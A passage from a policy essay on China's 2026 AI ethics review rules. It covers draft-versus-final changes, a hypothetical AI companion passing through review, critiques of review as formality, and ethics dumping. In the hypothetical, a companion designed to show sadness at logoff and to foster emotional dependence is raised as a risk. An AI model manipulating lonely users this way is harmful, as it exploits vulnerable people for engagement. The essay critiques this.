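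The final text is stricter than the draft in some respects. The draft required a committee only from organizations "with the necessary prerequisites", so a company could have claimed that it lacked the means to set one up. The adopted version removes that condition and refers back to the 2023 rule. That rule requires committees only for sensitive research, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an English translation, describes them as compulsory for every organization that develops AI. A company can therefore still argue that it needs no committee because its work is not sensitive. New "service centres" review projects for organizations without a capable committee, and the final text also bars them from re-examining projects they have reviewed.

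In another respect, the rules became weaker. Under the draft, applicants had to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", while the final version mentions only the risks of the expected application. A committee can still ask about abuse, but applicants no longer have an explicit duty to raise it. This is a significant loss because abuse is one of the dangers Li stressed in the interview.

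Much of the rest of the draft resembles what Li and Liu proposed in 2024: approval before work begins, repeated review afterwards, a list of high-risk activities that ministries can revise, committees with mixed expertise, and a chapter on education. The draft and their proposal may both draw on a common policy vocabulary. Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, sees a distinctively Chinese approach in the draft. In *人工智能时代的科技伦理* ("Science and technology ethics in the age of AI", 2025), Zhu contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which puts law above ethical principles and creates no ethics review. The Chinese rules use ethics and law together, which is close to Li's remark that ethical norms are no longer entirely soft.

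### An AI companion, from design to use

Li and Liu do not follow a product through such a system, so the example here is hypothetical. A university laboratory and a start-up plan an AI companion, a chatbot that stores details of its users' lives and offers affection to lonely people.

The engineers make the first decisions when they choose the training data, how human the companion seems, and how it responds when someone wants to log off. A companion that expresses sadness at that moment will probably keep people talking for longer, and only the team will know that the effect was deliberate. Value-sensitive design is meant for this stage. But if the start-up earns more when people talk for longer, the engineers have a reason not to examine these choices too closely. The project leader is also the first to judge whether the work is risky enough to need review. Zhou, Sun and Zhou warn that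 leading researchers often evade review, intentionally or not.

If the leader applies, the application must describe the algorithm, the data, the intended users and the expected risks, and include an emergency plan. The university's committee then decides how to review it. Two members can review a project if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, and the committee might think a chatbot qualifies. Otherwise at least five members meet, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or reject it. The AI measures do not require a psychologist, although one would be more likely than a lawyer to recognize emotional dependence. The committee may invite a psychologist as a non-voting adviser.

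The companion might then need re-examination, because the official list of high-risk AI work includes "human–machine integration systems" with a strong effect on behaviour, emotions or health. It isn't obvious that a chatbot counts, and a start-up eager to launch would say it doesn't. If it does, the provincial authority (or a ministry, if the university belongs to one) convenes a panel of experts, which has 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. The committee then makes its final decision in light of the panel's view.

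The project may skip this step if regulators already register or license it as a generative AI service and review its ethics as part of that process. That avoids duplicate work, but the regulators may be checking for different problems. The lawyers Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panoramic analysis of China's AI regulations") that the filing rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media apply to services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. An AI companion that quietly isolates individual users is a different kind of problem. China issued separate rules on humanlike interactive services in 2026, which suggests that regulators had noticed the gap.

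Once people are using the companion, the project leader must report any change in its risks. The committee should review the project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the high-risk list, and can suspend or stop it. These intervals are long for software. The start-up could change the underlying model several times between reviews, and a lonely person could become dependent within weeks. Agile governance would require a new review of each major update. A social experiment would also help. The laboratory could give the companion to half of a group of volunteers and, after three months, compare how much time the two halves spend with friends.

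Users have hardly any say in this, though the measures encourage public participation and call for channels for reporting violations. Zhu suggests gradually extending ethical norms to individual users, and mentions people harmed by addiction to AI. In the companion's case, that would put part of the burden on the people least able to resist using it.

The scientific community as a body makes none of the decisions. Engineers design the companion, their employer's committee reviews it, and officials choose the experts who check the result. Learned societies may write guidelines for their fields, but the measures do not require anyone to follow those guidelines. This is a smaller role than Li wanted for learned societies in 2014.

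### Can review be more than a formality?

The companion could pass through every step without anyone examining it seriously. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law professor at Beihang University, argues in *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System* that ethics review in China is often an empty formality. Zhou, Sun and Zhou had earlier explained that grant applications have tight deadlines, so committees stamp the paperwork without examining the project, and some never return to it after the money arrives. Most institutions and companies working in AI and similar fields had no committee, and some that knew they needed one deliberately avoided setting one up.

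Zhao attributes the trouble to confusion about the purpose of review. Review rests on social norms that nobody is legally compelled to accept, so it produces a moral judgement about whether an innovation is reasonable. On this view, review can give regulators useful evidence but is a poor substitute for them. Zhao would make review committees compulsory only in sensitive fields, which is close to the threshold in the 2023 measures, and would have regulators weigh the committees' findings alongside safety assessments before deciding what to do.

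Li's proposals answer part of Zhao's complaint. A committee with the right mix of expertise is better able to ask serious questions, and repeated risk assessment makes it harder to forget a project after approval. But the complaint is also about incentives, which training does not change. Committee members who fully understand an AI system may still approve it quickly if their employer needs the grant. Li's older proposal to let scientists and journalists check how research is evaluated seems to address this problem better. The 2023 measures require organizations to publish their review systems and procedures. If organizations also published the reasons for their decisions, with trade secrets removed, other specialists could see which committees had actually reviewed the projects.

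The government has begun testing the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that pilots would start in regions with national zones for AI innovation, and listed emotional dependence among the risks that had prompted them. In August the ministry said it was organizing ethics review and related services in several cities, according to the *Beijing News* (2026). The number of projects the committees changed or stopped would be more informative than the number of reviews they completed, which would not address Zhao's point.

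### Ethics dumping and international standards

Strict review at home creates another problem, because researchers can move their work elsewhere. In the interview, Li described ethics dumping as the transfer of research from countries with developed ethics governance to countries with weak norms. Wang, Wen and Li also include research that the home country might allow but that would be controversial there. They also call the practice "helicopter research", and their examples include genetic research on the San people of southern Africa, studies of cervical cancer screening in India, and the collection of blood samples from villagers in Anhui province.

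They also list the He Jiankui case, which does not fit their definition well, since He was a Chinese scientist working in China. Their figures are weak evidence, and the individual cases support their argument better. Of 65,991 studies on an American register of clinical trials in March 2024, 64 per cent were located only outside the United States, but a trial abroad may be ethical. In a Mexican survey they cite, 43.48 per cent of respondents considered ethics dumping common, but the survey measured opinion, not how common the practice is.

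None of those cases concerns AI, though Li mentioned AI and the cross-border use of data as matters that need international cooperation. The same problem could arise with AI. The start-up with the AI companion could test it first on teenagers in a country with no review, then bring home a finished product with impressive results. China's 2026 AI measures apply to work carried out within China and contain no provision on tests abroad, so on their own they would not prevent this.

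Li proposes the international standards and conventions already mentioned, and mechanisms for trust and consultation between countries. Wang, Wen and Li point to existing efforts, such as a global code of conduct for research in poor settings and a code for research with the San. For AI, they praise the recommendation on ethics that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. A group of 24 experts drafted it, and 193 member states spent more than 100 hours negotiating the text. So many states were able to agree partly because the recommendation is not binding.

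The 2024 paper differs in tone from the interview, in which Li rejected nationalism. It argues that China should learn from Western experience but resist a single Western set of values, and should stop "foreign forces" from exploiting gaps in Chinese regulation. China has good reason to review foreign projects carefully, because foreigners have taken blood from its villagers. But China is also a scientific power whose own researchers and companies could dump risky work on others, and the paper says much less about restraining them.

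In July 2026, China released an *International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, it covers the whole life of AI systems, sorts risks by type and level, and includes agile governance. It calls on countries to act according to their own circumstances, which is much weaker than a convention. The ministry's promise to help developing countries build their own capacity for ethics governance may do more against ethics dumping, which depends on some countries being unable to review what others send them.
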